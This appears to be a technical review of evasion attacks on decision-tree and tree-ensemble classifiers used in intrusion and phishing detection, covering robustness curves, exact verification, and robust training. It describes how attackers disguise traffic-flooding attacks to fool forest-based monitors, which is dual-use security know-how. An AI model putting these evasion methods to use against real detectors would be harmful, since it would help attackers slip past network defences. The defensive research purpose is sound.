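# Patching Trained Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks, and the Cost in Benign Accuracy

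## Decision trees, ensembles and evasion attacks

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input through a sequence of simple tests. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the counts of packets and bytes a device sent in one minute. Each test compares one feature with a fixed threshold, and the result determines the next test, until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the class label. Practitioners usually combine many trees into an ensemble. Ensembles train quickly and work well on tables of numbers. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, still describes them as the strongest and most widely used option for data that summarise network traffic.

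Security teams use these models to detect phishing pages and network intrusions, which gives attackers a reason to fool the models. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. Defenders can respond by training a new model or by patching the old one, which means changing the trained model, or how people use it, without growing its trees again.

### From tests to leaf regions

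Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, define a tree recursively. A tree is either a leaf with a label, or a node that holds a feature, a threshold and two smaller trees. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at most the threshold, and right otherwise. Their example has two features:

```
feature 2 ≤ 10?
├─ yes → feature 1 ≤ 5?
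│         ├─ yes → class +1
│         └─ no  → class −1
└─ no  → the rest of the tree
```

The input (6, 8) has true class −1. Its second feature is 8, so it goes left at the first node. Its first feature is 6, so it goes right at the second node and gets −1, which is correct. Lowering the first feature by one, to (5, 8), moves the input to the neighbouring leaf, where it gets +1. This change need not affect the input's true class.

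The tests on the path to a leaf determine its leaf region, the set of inputs that reach it. Because each test concerns a single feature, the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, write it as one interval per feature, where each endpoint is either a threshold from the path or infinite. The −1 leaf above has the region $(5, \infty) \times (-\infty, 10]$. Every input in that box gets the same answer, however far it is from the boundary.

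### Where the training data run out

A learning algorithm picks tests that separate the training examples of different classes, then labels each leaf according to the examples in it. These examples rarely fill the leaf's box. In *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, Wang, He and Hahn (2022) distinguish the leaf region, which can extend to infinity, from the smaller, finite box that the leaf's training data span. Their models predict quantities rather than classes, but the geometry is the same. If all the training examples in the −1 leaf had a first feature between 6 and 9, an input with a first feature of nine million would still get −1.

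Gaps between training examples cause a milder version of this problem. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that a random forest uses the midpoints between neighbouring training values as candidate thresholds. If the nearest examples on either side have values 4 and 6, the threshold goes at 5, although 4.2 or 5.9 would separate them just as well. The threshold's position within the gap is a convention, so an input that crosses it may not have crossed a real boundary between classes.

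Unlike ordinary trees with constant leaves, some tree models account for an input's distance from the training data. *The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) describes forests whose predictions move back toward the prior as inputs get farther from the data, and *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes trees whose predictive uncertainty increases with that distance.

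### Votes and sums

A random forest grows each tree on a different random resample of the training data, with random selection of features as well. For classification, the trees vote. Boosted trees work by addition instead: the algorithm adds trees one after another, each making a small correction to the total so far, and every leaf holds a number rather than a class. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give the rule for two classes. Add up the leaf values,

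$$f(x) = \sum_{t} f_t(x),$$

and predict +1 if the total is above zero, −1 otherwise. With three trees giving 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5 the total is 0.2, so the class is +1. If a small change to the input moves the second tree from its 0.3 leaf to a −0.1 leaf, the total drops to −0.2 and the class flips, though two of the three trees have not moved at all.

An input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues call the ordered list of those leaves the input's output configuration, which determines the ensemble's answer. The inputs that share a configuration also form a box, the overlap of the leaves' regions. Some lists of leaves are impossible because their regions do not overlap. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires a feature to be below 3 and a leaf that requires the same feature to be above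 4.

Even so, the possible configurations quickly outnumber the data. For a dataset of California house prices with only eight features, Devos and his co-authors trained a boosted ensemble of eight trees, each at most five tests deep, and counted 385,214 possible configurations. The dataset has 20,600 examples. If every example had its own configuration, about 95% of the configurations would still be empty. The ensemble makes a prediction for each of these too, which gives an attacker many empty configurations to search. The number also grows fast as trees are added. It was 62,248 with six trees, and ensembles in real use often have a hundred or more.

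### Evasion and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, which happens once a model is in use, from poisoning, which tampers with training. It also classifies attackers by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's structure. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the kind of model but not its thresholds.

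White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but models should be tested against them, because a model that withstands attacks only while its thresholds stay secret could fail once they leak. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which are new attacks designed with knowledge of a model's defence. These matter a lot for patches, because a patch that stops earlier attacks may do nothing against an attacker who has studied it.

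A model of an attacker specifies what the attacker can change as well as what the attacker knows. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese describe the possible changes with a function $A$ that maps each input $x$ to the set $A(x)$ of inputs the attacker could turn it into. Their motivating example is a loan applicant who guesses that the lender's model favours unmarried people and lies about her marital status. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies any member of $A(x)$. Two versions of $A$ cover nearly all the work on patching trees.

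The first attacker may move every feature a little. Fix a number ε, the perturbation radius, and let

$$A_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every feature } i\}.$$

This is a box centred on the original input. In the small tree above, no change within ε = 0.9 alters the prediction for the input (6, 8), but a change within ε = 1 can. The value of ε means little without its units, which differ between studies. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) uses values up to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. Zaro uses a logarithmic scale, where ε = 0.2 means roughly doubling a typical feature.

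An ensemble's robustness to this attacker seems to depend heavily on which features the attacker controls. Kantchelian and his co-authors found tree ensembles the most brittle of the models they compared on handwritten digits, which included a deep neural network. Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker alter every feature of network records in the UNSW-NB15 dataset, and a random forest's accuracy fell from 96% on unaltered records to an average of 18% across their range of ε. Zaro used a different traffic dataset and froze the features an attacker cannot set directly, such as the replies of the victim's machine, which left 42 of 82 features open to change. An exact search showed that a random forest still detected at least 99.8% of attack records at ε = 0.2. Zaro suspects that many of the forest's tests use the frozen features, but has not verified this. The datasets also differ, so it is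 unclear how much of the gap comes from the frozen features.

The second attacker has a job to do and cannot do it quietly. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests with a forged return address to somebody's household device, and the device's replies flood a third party. The attack is worthless below a certain volume, and packets that have already crossed the network cannot be taken back. So traffic counts only go up:

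$$A_{\text{vol}}(x) = \{x' : x'_i \ge x_i \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } x'_j \ge m_j \text{ for the counts } j \text{ the attack drives up}\}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the volume the attacker wants. Studies of this attacker report attack impact, the number of attack packets per minute, instead of ε. Changes are not limited to a small radius, so a device that normally sends ten packets a minute may suddenly send a thousand. Real networks rule out some combinations (an Ethernet frame has at least 64 bytes, so ten packets must total at least 640 bytes), but $A_{\text{vol}}$ itself does not stop a count from growing.

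### Catching attacks with a model that has never seen one

A hundredfold jump in traffic is usually easy to notice. *AdIoTack* (Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, 2022) builds a monitor for nine Internet-of-Things devices, including a smart speaker, light bulbs and cameras. Once a minute, the monitor counts each device's packets and bytes in eight kinds of traffic, and a random forest uses these 16 counts to predict which device produced the traffic. The forest was trained on 668,415 minutes of benign traffic.

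The monitor detects attacks using the share of trees that agree on a device's identity. If 95% of the trees classify the device as an "Amazon Echo", the classification score is 0.95. An attack on the device pushes some of its counts outside their normal range, so some trees classify it as a different device and the score falls. For each device, the researchers calculated the mean score on training data, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, and set the alarm threshold at μ − σ. The Echo had a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the monitor flags any score below 0.84. For a LiFX light bulb, which the forest classified with less confidence, the threshold is 0.57.

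An attacker therefore needs to keep 84% of the trees voting "Echo", or only 57% of them voting "LiFX". This is possible because a tree keeps voting for a device while the input stays in one of that device's leaf regions, and many of those regions have no upper limit on the count the attacker is inflating. Pashamokhtari and his co-authors kept enough trees voting for the device by adding other packets, amounting to less than 15% of the attack itself. In a live test on three devices, the disguised attacks scored above the threshold in every minute but one, when a network fault lost some of the packets. Undisguised attacks of the same size scored below it. For a Philips Hue bulb, however, with a threshold of 0.98, their search found no way to disguise either of the two reflection attacks they tried.

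*AdIoTack* argues for leaving attacks out of the training data because an IoT device does only a few things. Its benign behaviour is a bounded set that a model can learn, while the set of possible attacks has no bound, and a model that learns known attacks may miss new ones. Zaro's results are evidence against this as a general rule. On a standard intrusion-detection benchmark, with thresholds set so that about 1% of benign records raise an alarm, two detectors trained only on benign traffic caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attack records on average. A random forest trained on other families of attack caught 76.2% of records from a family it had never seen. Zaro's explanation is that benign traffic contains a long tail of odd but harmless records, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to trigger an alarm. Neither of the benign-only detectors was a device classifier, and *AdIoTack*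 itself expects trouble with laptops and phones, whose traffic depends on what their owners are doing. The argument probably holds for light bulbs, but it would be unwise to extend it much further.

### Why gradients do not help

Most research on evasion has dealt with neural networks, where the standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. This works because neural networks are smooth enough functions. A decision tree is a step function, so its gradient is zero inside each leaf region, where the output is constant, and undefined at the boundaries between regions. The gradient therefore gives an attacker no direction to follow.

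An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can try to estimate one by changing each feature by a small amount δ and dividing the change in error by δ. On a tree, the estimate is zero unless the change crosses a threshold. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees, on data about phishing web addresses and averaged its accuracy over perturbation radii from 0 to 0.3. The average was 0.980 against ZOO, which estimates gradients this way, compared with 0.981 under no attack. Against Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, it was 0.362. Giving ZOO more queries made no difference on that dataset, which suggests that it failed because the surface is flat rather than because it had too few queries, though all these figures come from single runs on 300 test inputs. The gap was smaller for a random forest, which averaged 0.915 against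 ZOO and 0.793 against Square Attack.

A weak attack can mislead anyone judging a defence, because an ensemble can look almost invulnerable when the attack is unsuited to trees. Attacks that suit trees work with the leaves directly. The method of Zhang et al. starts from an input that already fools the ensemble and moves it closer to the original input by changing the leaf reached in one tree at a time. Kantchelian et al. proved that finding the smallest successful change exactly is NP-complete in general, though solvers can find it for many practical models.

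Researchers have also designed training methods that account for attackers. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) grows each tree to minimise its error under attack at every step. This doesn't help a forest already in service that was trained without considering attackers. Its operator can still add tests, relabel leaves, change how the trees are read or refuse some inputs. But any of these changes can also alter how the model treats some benign inputs, which may lower benign accuracy (the share of unattacked inputs the model classifies correctly) or raise the false-positive rate (the share of benign inputs it flags as malicious).

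## Measuring robustness as attacks grow stronger

A patch might stop every attack that changes a feature by 1% and none that changes it by 5%. Accuracy measured at one attack strength would not show this difference, so researchers measure robustness over a range of strengths. They first work out how far an attacker has to move a single input for the attack to succeed.

### From one input to a curve

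Let $c(x)$ be the class that a model gives to input $x$, and let $y$ be the true class. The smallest evading change is the least an attacker can alter $x$ and still get a wrong answer:

$$r^*(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \max_i |\delta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$, and the size of the overall change is the largest change to any single feature. An input the model already misclassifies has $r^* = 0$. In the small tree from the previous section, the input (6, 8) has $r^* = 1$, because lowering its first feature from 6 to 5 is enough to make the tree misclassify it. Kantchelian and colleagues also measure size in other ways, such as the number of features changed, which suits an attacker whose effort depends on how many features they change rather than how far they move them.

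Adversarial accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs with $r^*(x) > \varepsilon$. It equals benign accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows, because the larger box contains the smaller one. A robustness curve plots adversarial accuracy against ε. Intrusion detection studies often plot the share of attack records detected instead. That curve can slope upwards if the horizontal axis is attack impact, because a larger flooding attack is harder to hide.

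Rajhans and Khawarev reduce the curve to one number, the normalised area under it:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

In practice, accuracy is measured at ten values of ε and the points are joined with straight lines. Each input counts as correct until ε reaches its $r^*$, so the normalized area under the curve is the average of $\min(r^*(x), \varepsilon_{\max})$ over the test inputs, divided by $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The XGBoost model that scored 0.362 under Square Attack, with $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.3$, was therefore fooled at about 0.11 standard deviations on average, if inputs that the attack never fooled count as 0.3.

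An average can hide a lot. Here are two made-up models:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

For model A the area is (0.96/2 + 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.00/2) / 3 = 0.56, and the same calculation gives 0.56 for model B. But model A is far better against an attacker limited to ε = 0.1, and useless against one who can reach 0.3. Model B also misclassifies a fifth of benign inputs, which can't be read from the area. With $\varepsilon_{\max}$ = 0.2, model A would lead by 0.765 to 0.625, so the choice of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ can decide which model looks better.

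This can mislead in real studies as well. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, attacked a neural network with two gradient methods, PGD and the simpler FGSM, and computed the area under each attack's curve of success rate against ε. At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled the network on 74.6% of inputs and FGSM on 63.7%. Yet PGD has the smaller area, 52.9 against 64.1, probably because they ran it only up to ε = 0.1 but ran FGSM up to 0.3, and attacks succeed more often at higher ε. Areas are comparable only over the same range, and a study of a patch should show the curves alongside them.

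### Exact answers for one tree

For a single tree, $r^*$ is easy to compute exactly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that each leaf region is a box. For every leaf with a wrong label, the method computes how far each feature of $x$ lies outside the leaf's interval for that feature, counting zero if it lies inside. The largest of these gaps is the radius an attacker needs to reach the leaf. The smallest such radius over all the wrong-label leaves is $r^*(x)$.

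Suppose the unspecified branch of the small tree is a single leaf with class +1. The input (6, 8) has true class −1, so there are two wrong leaves to check:

| Wrong leaf | Gap in feature 1 | Gap in feature 2 | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 ≤ 5, feature 2 ≤ 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| feature 2 > 10 | 0 | 2 | just over 2 |

The answer is 1. One pass through the tree is enough, and the time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

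The same kind of check works for the attacker who floods a network. This attacker's options $A_{\text{vol}}(x)$ also form a box, with a minimum for each feature and no maximum. The attacker can reach a leaf exactly when the leaf's upper limit on every feature is at or above that feature's minimum. The leaf's lower limits don't matter, because the attacker can always send more.

### Why ensembles are harder

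With many trees, the attacker needs a combination of leaves that a single input can reach and whose values add up to the wrong answer. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and the solver must satisfy at least one condition in every clause.

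Each clause gets its own tree, which tests the clause's three variables. An input that fails the clause reaches a leaf worth minus the total number of clauses, and every other leaf is worth +1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13, while one that fails a single clause scores 12 − 13 = −1. Some input gets a positive score if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to search any ensemble for a positive score would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

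Ensembles trained on real data are usually less contrived than this. Kantchelian and his co-authors find $r^*$ for many of them with a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can then search for the best solution. The program has three kinds of variable:

- $p_i$, which is 1 if the altered input passes test $i$ and 0 if it fails;
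- $l_k$, which is 1 if the altered input reaches leaf $k$ and 0 otherwise;
- $b$, the size of the change, which the solver minimises.

The constraints ensure that these variables describe a possible input. An input that passes "feature 1 ≤ 5" must also pass "feature 1 ≤ 7", so the tests on one feature, sorted by threshold, satisfy $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K$. In each tree, the leaf variables add up to 1. At each node, the program allows a leaf on the "yes" side only if the test variable is 1, and a leaf on the "no" side only if it is 0. One more constraint requires the sum of the chosen leaves' values to give the wrong class, which means $\sum_k v_k l_k \ge 0$ if the original input scored below zero.

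For the small tree and the input (6, 8), let $p_1$ stand for "feature 1 ≤ 5" and $p_2$ for "feature 2 ≤ 10". Call the leaves $l_A$ (class +1, both tests passed), $l_B$ (class −1) and $l_C$ (class +1, feature 2 above 10). The whole program is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } & b \\
\text{subject to } & l_A + l_B + l_C = 1 \\
& l_A + l_B = p_2 = 1 - l_C \\
& l_A \le p_1 \le 1 - l_B \\
& l_A - l_B + l_C \ge 0 \\
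& b \ge p_1, \quad b \ge 2(1 - p_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line gives the size of each change: 1 to pass the first test and 2 to fail the second. The solver can choose leaf $A$ with a change of 1 or leaf $C$ with a change of 2, so it returns 1, as before. A real ensemble has thousands of these variables. The format can also encode constraints on the data. For example, one extra equation can require that exactly one of several yes-or-no features is on.

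### Bounds from above and below

Exact search can take too long, in which case researchers settle for bounds. Kantchelian and his co-authors ran the solver on a boosted model that they had hardened against attack, and it had not finished after a day.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on $r^*$, the size of the smallest change that evades the model. If an attack fools the model with a change of 0.3, $r^*$ is at most 0.3, but a better attack might need only 0.1. Verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size can succeed. Similarly, accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, and verified accuracy, the share of inputs with a proof at radius ε, is a lower bound.

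The crudest proof takes the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up their values. The three trees from earlier give 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, for a total of 0.2. If, within ε, the first tree can drop to 0.25 and the second to 0.15, while the third cannot change, the worst total is −0.1 and the proof fails. But if the first tree's 0.25 leaf and the second tree's 0.15 leaf do not overlap, no input reaches both. The worst total an input can produce is then 0.05, so the model is safe.

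Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by taking two trees, listing the pairs of leaves that overlap, and treating each overlap as a new box to compare with the next tree. This works because a set of axis-aligned boxes always has a common overlap if every pair in it overlaps. For large ensembles, they merge trees in groups and can stop at any point with a valid but looser bound. On a robustly trained boosted model for handwritten digits, with 200 trees, they verified 78% of test images at ε = 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the mixed-integer program.

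Attacks can miss by a wide margin. On an ordinary boosted model for digits, with 200 trees for each of ten classes, Zhang and colleagues compared several attacks with the exact answer:

| Method | Size of change, relative to the exact minimum | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 375 |
| Their attack, one leaf at a time | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube | 4.00 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
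| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

Testing this model only with SignOPT would make it appear almost fourteen times as robust as it is. SignOPT and HopSkipJump use only the predicted class and move along the boundary between classes, looking for a point closer to the original input. With trees, this boundary is stepped like a staircase, so reaching a closer point may require moving farther away first, and the attacks stop instead of doing so.

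A robustness curve requires a search for every test input, so the computing time adds up. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that successful attacks on an ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. Their method identifies these features quickly and uses them to speed up later searches.

### How weak attacks flatter a model

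The July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarev shows that published robustness scores can depend heavily on the attack used. XGBoost looked nearly invulnerable on phishing data under ZOO but fared badly under Square Attack. ZOO estimates gradients as zero unless a probe crosses a threshold, so it mostly moves in an effectively random direction.

The pattern held on all four security datasets. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the average gap between XGBoost's two areas ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 across the datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. On HIKARI-2021, a set of encrypted traffic records, the area was 0.997 under ZOO and 0.438 under Square Attack.

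An attack can avoid gradients and still be weak, though. On the UNSW-NB15 network records, a random forest had an area of 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack, where its accuracy was close to zero for every ε above 0.167. Square Attack uses the model's scores, which show whether a change has brought an input closer to the boundary. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label, which shows whether the input has crossed it. HopSkipJump also ran on fewer inputs, 120 compared with 300, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

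Even the low figures are upper bounds on robustness, because Square Attack had only 150 queries per input. Rajhans and Khawarev expect larger budgets to expose more weakness, and they recommend using the result from the strongest available attack as the headline figure. A stricter method is to run several attacks on each input and count the input as robust only if all of them fail.

### A case where the trees held

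Zaro's November 2026 study reached nearly the opposite result, which is convincing because the search was exact. The data were a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of benign and malicious network records. Zaro kept the false-positive rate at about 1% and altered attack records with ε up to 0.5, enough to multiply a typical feature by about five. He regards this as a stress test, not something a real attacker would do.

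Zaro's black-box attack, SimBA, goes through the features in random order and tries adding or subtracting ε, keeping any change that lowers the model's maliciousness score. At ε = 0.5, the random forest still detected 99.8% of altered records and XGBoost 99.3%. But SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it could miss a leaf between them. Zaro therefore wrote a second attack that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values just below and just above them. Against this attack, the random forest detected 99.3% of altered records and XGBoost 99.2%.

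Both attacks change one feature at a time, so they could miss a combination of changes that evades detection. The mixed-integer program doesn't have this weakness. It was run on a sample of up to 200 records from each attack family in each of five runs. At ε = 0.5, the forest's detection rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%, and XGBoost's was between 99.3% and 99.7%. These are ranges because the solver could not settle 49 records across all runs. By contrast, a small convolutional neural network's detection rate fell to 18.7% under SimBA.

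The frozen features and different units covered in the previous section probably explain part of why one forest collapses at 0.167 while another holds at 0.5. The two studies also count failures differently. Rajhans and Khawarev measure accuracy on all records, so a benign record that an attack pushes into the malicious class counts as a failure. Zaro counts only malicious records that evade detection. Zaro's measure is closer to the actual threat, because an attacker trying to hide gains nothing from having benign records misclassified.

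Zaro's exact search proves that almost no evasion exists as long as the features he froze stay fixed. It doesn't cover an attacker who can influence the victim's replies, for instance by choosing requests that produce longer ones. The main experiment also split records at random, so near-identical records from one attack session could appear in both training and test data. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the lowest detection rates for ε up to 0.2 were 98.5% for the forest and 98.2% for XGBoost, slightly worse than with the random split but still high.

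More importantly, a good robustness curve is not evidence that a detector will catch a new kind of attack, because every test record was an altered version of an attack the model had already learned. XGBoost detected 99.7% of these records at ε = 0.2, but an average of only 40.2% of records from attack families left out of its training.

### Attacking the patched model

A fair test of a patched forest uses an adaptive attack, which searches again for an input in $A(x)$ that fools the patched model. If a defender collects a thousand successful attacks, patches the forest and finds that they all now fail, this shows only that the patch covers those thousand points. An attacker may still succeed by using a nearby empty output configuration.

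Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a model against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, and against those attacks it became the most robust of all the models they tested. But small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than they fooled the original model. Testing it only against the first kind of attack would not have revealed this.

El-Mahmoud and his co-authors attacked their neural network, then repaired the altered records to obey the rules of network protocols. At ε = 0.1 the repair cut PGD's success rate from 74.6% to 58.8%. But PGD's search did not account for the repair, which incidentally undid some of its changes. An adaptive attacker would search only among valid records, an experiment the researchers leave to future work. The 58.8% is therefore a lower bound on the success rate such an attacker could achieve.

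Patched trees are easier to test properly than most defended models. After a defender adds a test or relabels a leaf, the model is still a set of trees, so the same mixed-integer program applies with a few constraints or leaf values changed. If the patch refuses suspicious inputs, the program also needs a constraint that the altered input does not trigger the refusal rule. When the solver fails to finish, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the patch works.

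Some researchers think this is too pessimistic about networks. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders rarely know which model or features a detector uses. Outsiders can't query the detector either, because it doesn't send its verdicts to the people whose traffic it monitors. They argue that an intruder with enough access to query it would hardly need a mathematical attack. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, reply in effect that secrecy is a poor defence and that operators should know their worst case.

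A robustness test should account for the limits of the attacker's knowledge when it is used to estimate how often attacks will succeed next year, but not when it is used to compare two patches. A comparison that accounts for those limits may favor whichever patch the tester's attack was least adapted to.

### Changes that real traffic could produce

A network attacker can change the packets it sends but cannot directly edit the features the detector computes from them. These features are often totals, averages and extremes, and it may be impossible to work back from them to packets. Jin and Apostolaki call an altered input realisable if it corresponds to a valid sequence of packets the attacker can produce. They also require the input to keep its meaning. Delaying the packets of an internet phone call might make it look like web browsing, but the call would be unusable.

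elShehaby and Matrawy describe several reasons why features resist free adjustment:

- Some have few legal values. A flag that is already 1 can't go any higher, and many protocol numbers have no assigned meaning.
- Others depend on the victim, such as the number of bytes sent in reply.
- Many move together. An attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, if everything else stays the same.
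- Changing one feature disturbs others. Making one packet longer to raise the maximum packet length also raises the average and the total, and these side effects may help the attacker or expose the attack.

A test that ignores these rules lets the attacker do impossible things and makes the model look weaker than it is. Weak attacks make the model look stronger, so a study that combines a weak search with impossible inputs has two errors of unknown size in opposite directions. Rajhans and Khawarev's study may have both errors, since their attacks change each feature independently and they acknowledge that some of the resulting records could not exist.

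Zaro measured how often attacks produce impossible records by checking eight identities that must hold in any real record, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. All eight held for every unaltered test record. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of altered records broke a given identity, depending on the attack and ε. He then reran the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The forest's detection rate at ε = 0.5 went from 99.8% to 99.7%, and XGBoost's from 99.3% to 99.4%. The impossible records had not distorted this result, though Zaro notes that passing eight checks doesn't guarantee that a matching packet sequence exists.

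PANTS, a system built by Jin and Apostolaki, works directly with packets. A conventional attack first proposes a change that would make the classifier err. A constraint solver then searches for a packet sequence close to that proposal that obeys the network's rules, stays within the attacker's limits and preserves the traffic's meaning. If none exists, PANTS drops parts of the proposed change and tries again, keeping the parts that contribute most to misclassification. It works on both random forests and neural networks. Across three traffic-classification tasks, its median success rate was 35.31%, 70% higher than one earlier method and twice that of another.

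A radius in feature space can also be a poor guide to how much effort a realisable attack takes. Jin and Apostolaki note that one dummy packet, sent soon after another, can push a record's features outside the region that a feature-level proof covers. This takes the attacker almost no effort. A proof at radius ε may therefore cover thousands of changes that no one could make but miss an easy one.

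### Between the test points

All these measures depend on the test inputs chosen, so another sample from the same source could give a different result. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small tree and two sets of test points that lie close together. The tree has a robustness of 0.7 on one set and 0.4 on the other, because more points in the second set fall near a boundary.

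To fix this, they propose a stricter measure called resilience. A model is stable on an input if no allowed attack changes its answer, and robust if that answer is also correct. It is resilient on $x$ if it is robust on $x$ and stable on every point in a neighbourhood $N(x)$, which represents the inputs that the sample might have contained instead. The definition requires only stability on the neighbours because nobody knows their true classes. In their example, resilience is 0.4 on both sets.

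An input has infinitely many neighbours, so we can't test them all. Calzavara and colleagues instead analyse the trees without any test data and mark out regions where no attack can change the prediction. If the whole neighbourhood of a robust input lies inside such a region, the input is resilient. For large ensembles the method finds only part of the stable area, so it can understate resilience but never overstate it.

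Resilience adds little in the simplest case, where the attacker can move every feature by up to ε and the neighbourhood extends η in every direction. An attacker starting from some neighbour can then reach any point within ε + η of $x$, so resilience is the same as ordinary robustness at radius ε + η, which one can read off the robustness curve. For example, the input (6, 8), with $r^* = 1$, is robust at ε = 0.9 but not resilient with η = 0.5, since 1.4 is more than 1. Resilience is more informative when the attacker's options have a different shape from the neighbourhood, as in the example with the two test sets.

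A defender who patches a tree by adjusting its leaves until a fixed set of inputs withstands attack may have moved the boundaries only far enough to protect those inputs. Testing on fresh data will reveal some of this problem, and checking the neighbourhoods around inputs will reveal more.

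## How patching differs from retraining

Retraining chooses a tree's splits again, whereas a patch keeps the feature, threshold and position of every split the learning algorithm chose. A defender can still add a check before a leaf, change the leaf's label, evaluate the tree differently or decline to answer for some inputs.

A patch may still use the training data. Robust relabelling, for example, uses the training samples to decide which leaf labels to change. An added check counts as a patch here only if the defender fixes its form beforehand, as in "flag this input if its packet count exceeds the benign maximum". A defender who keeps adding tests, picking each one by searching the data for a good split, is growing the tree further, which is effectively retraining.

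### Training with the attacker in mind

Adversarial boosting, from 2016, adds successful attacks to the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues used it on a model that tells handwritten 2s from 6s. Before growing each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, looking for the changes that hurt the current model most. They added the altered images with their correct labels and grew the next tree on the doubled dataset. Over 1,000 rounds, they generated more than 11 million altered images. The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model.

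The trees from the early rounds are not trained on the attacks found later, and they stay in the final model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that this is why the hardened model was still weak against small changes to many pixels. Their method accounts for the attacker when choosing each split. An attacker can push any sample within ε of a threshold to either side, so the method scores the threshold by the worst arrangement of those samples. With $k$ such samples there can be $2^k$ arrangements. For boosted trees, the method checks only four: leave the samples where they are, send them all left, send them all right, or swap their sides. On the same 2s and 6s, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this raised the average smallest change needed to evade the model from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%.

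Calzavara and colleagues, who designed TREANT, object that four arrangements can miss the most harmful one. They also point out that a later split can give the attacker a better route through the tree. In their small example, a split that looks like an improvement raises the loss under attack from 3.7 to 3.75. TREANT passes constraints down the tree so that the attacker gains nothing by changing route, and with these constraints the same split lowers the loss to 3. The researchers tested forests on credit-card default data using ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Against the strongest attacker, TREANT scored 0.744, adversarial boosting 0.622 and the four-case method 0.613.

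TREANT is slow because it runs a numerical solver for every candidate split. GROOT, which Vos and Verwer (2020) introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaces the solver with a formula. GROOT scores splits by Gini impurity, which is $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$ for a group with a share $p$ of malicious samples. A pure group scores 0 and an even mix scores 0.5. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better.

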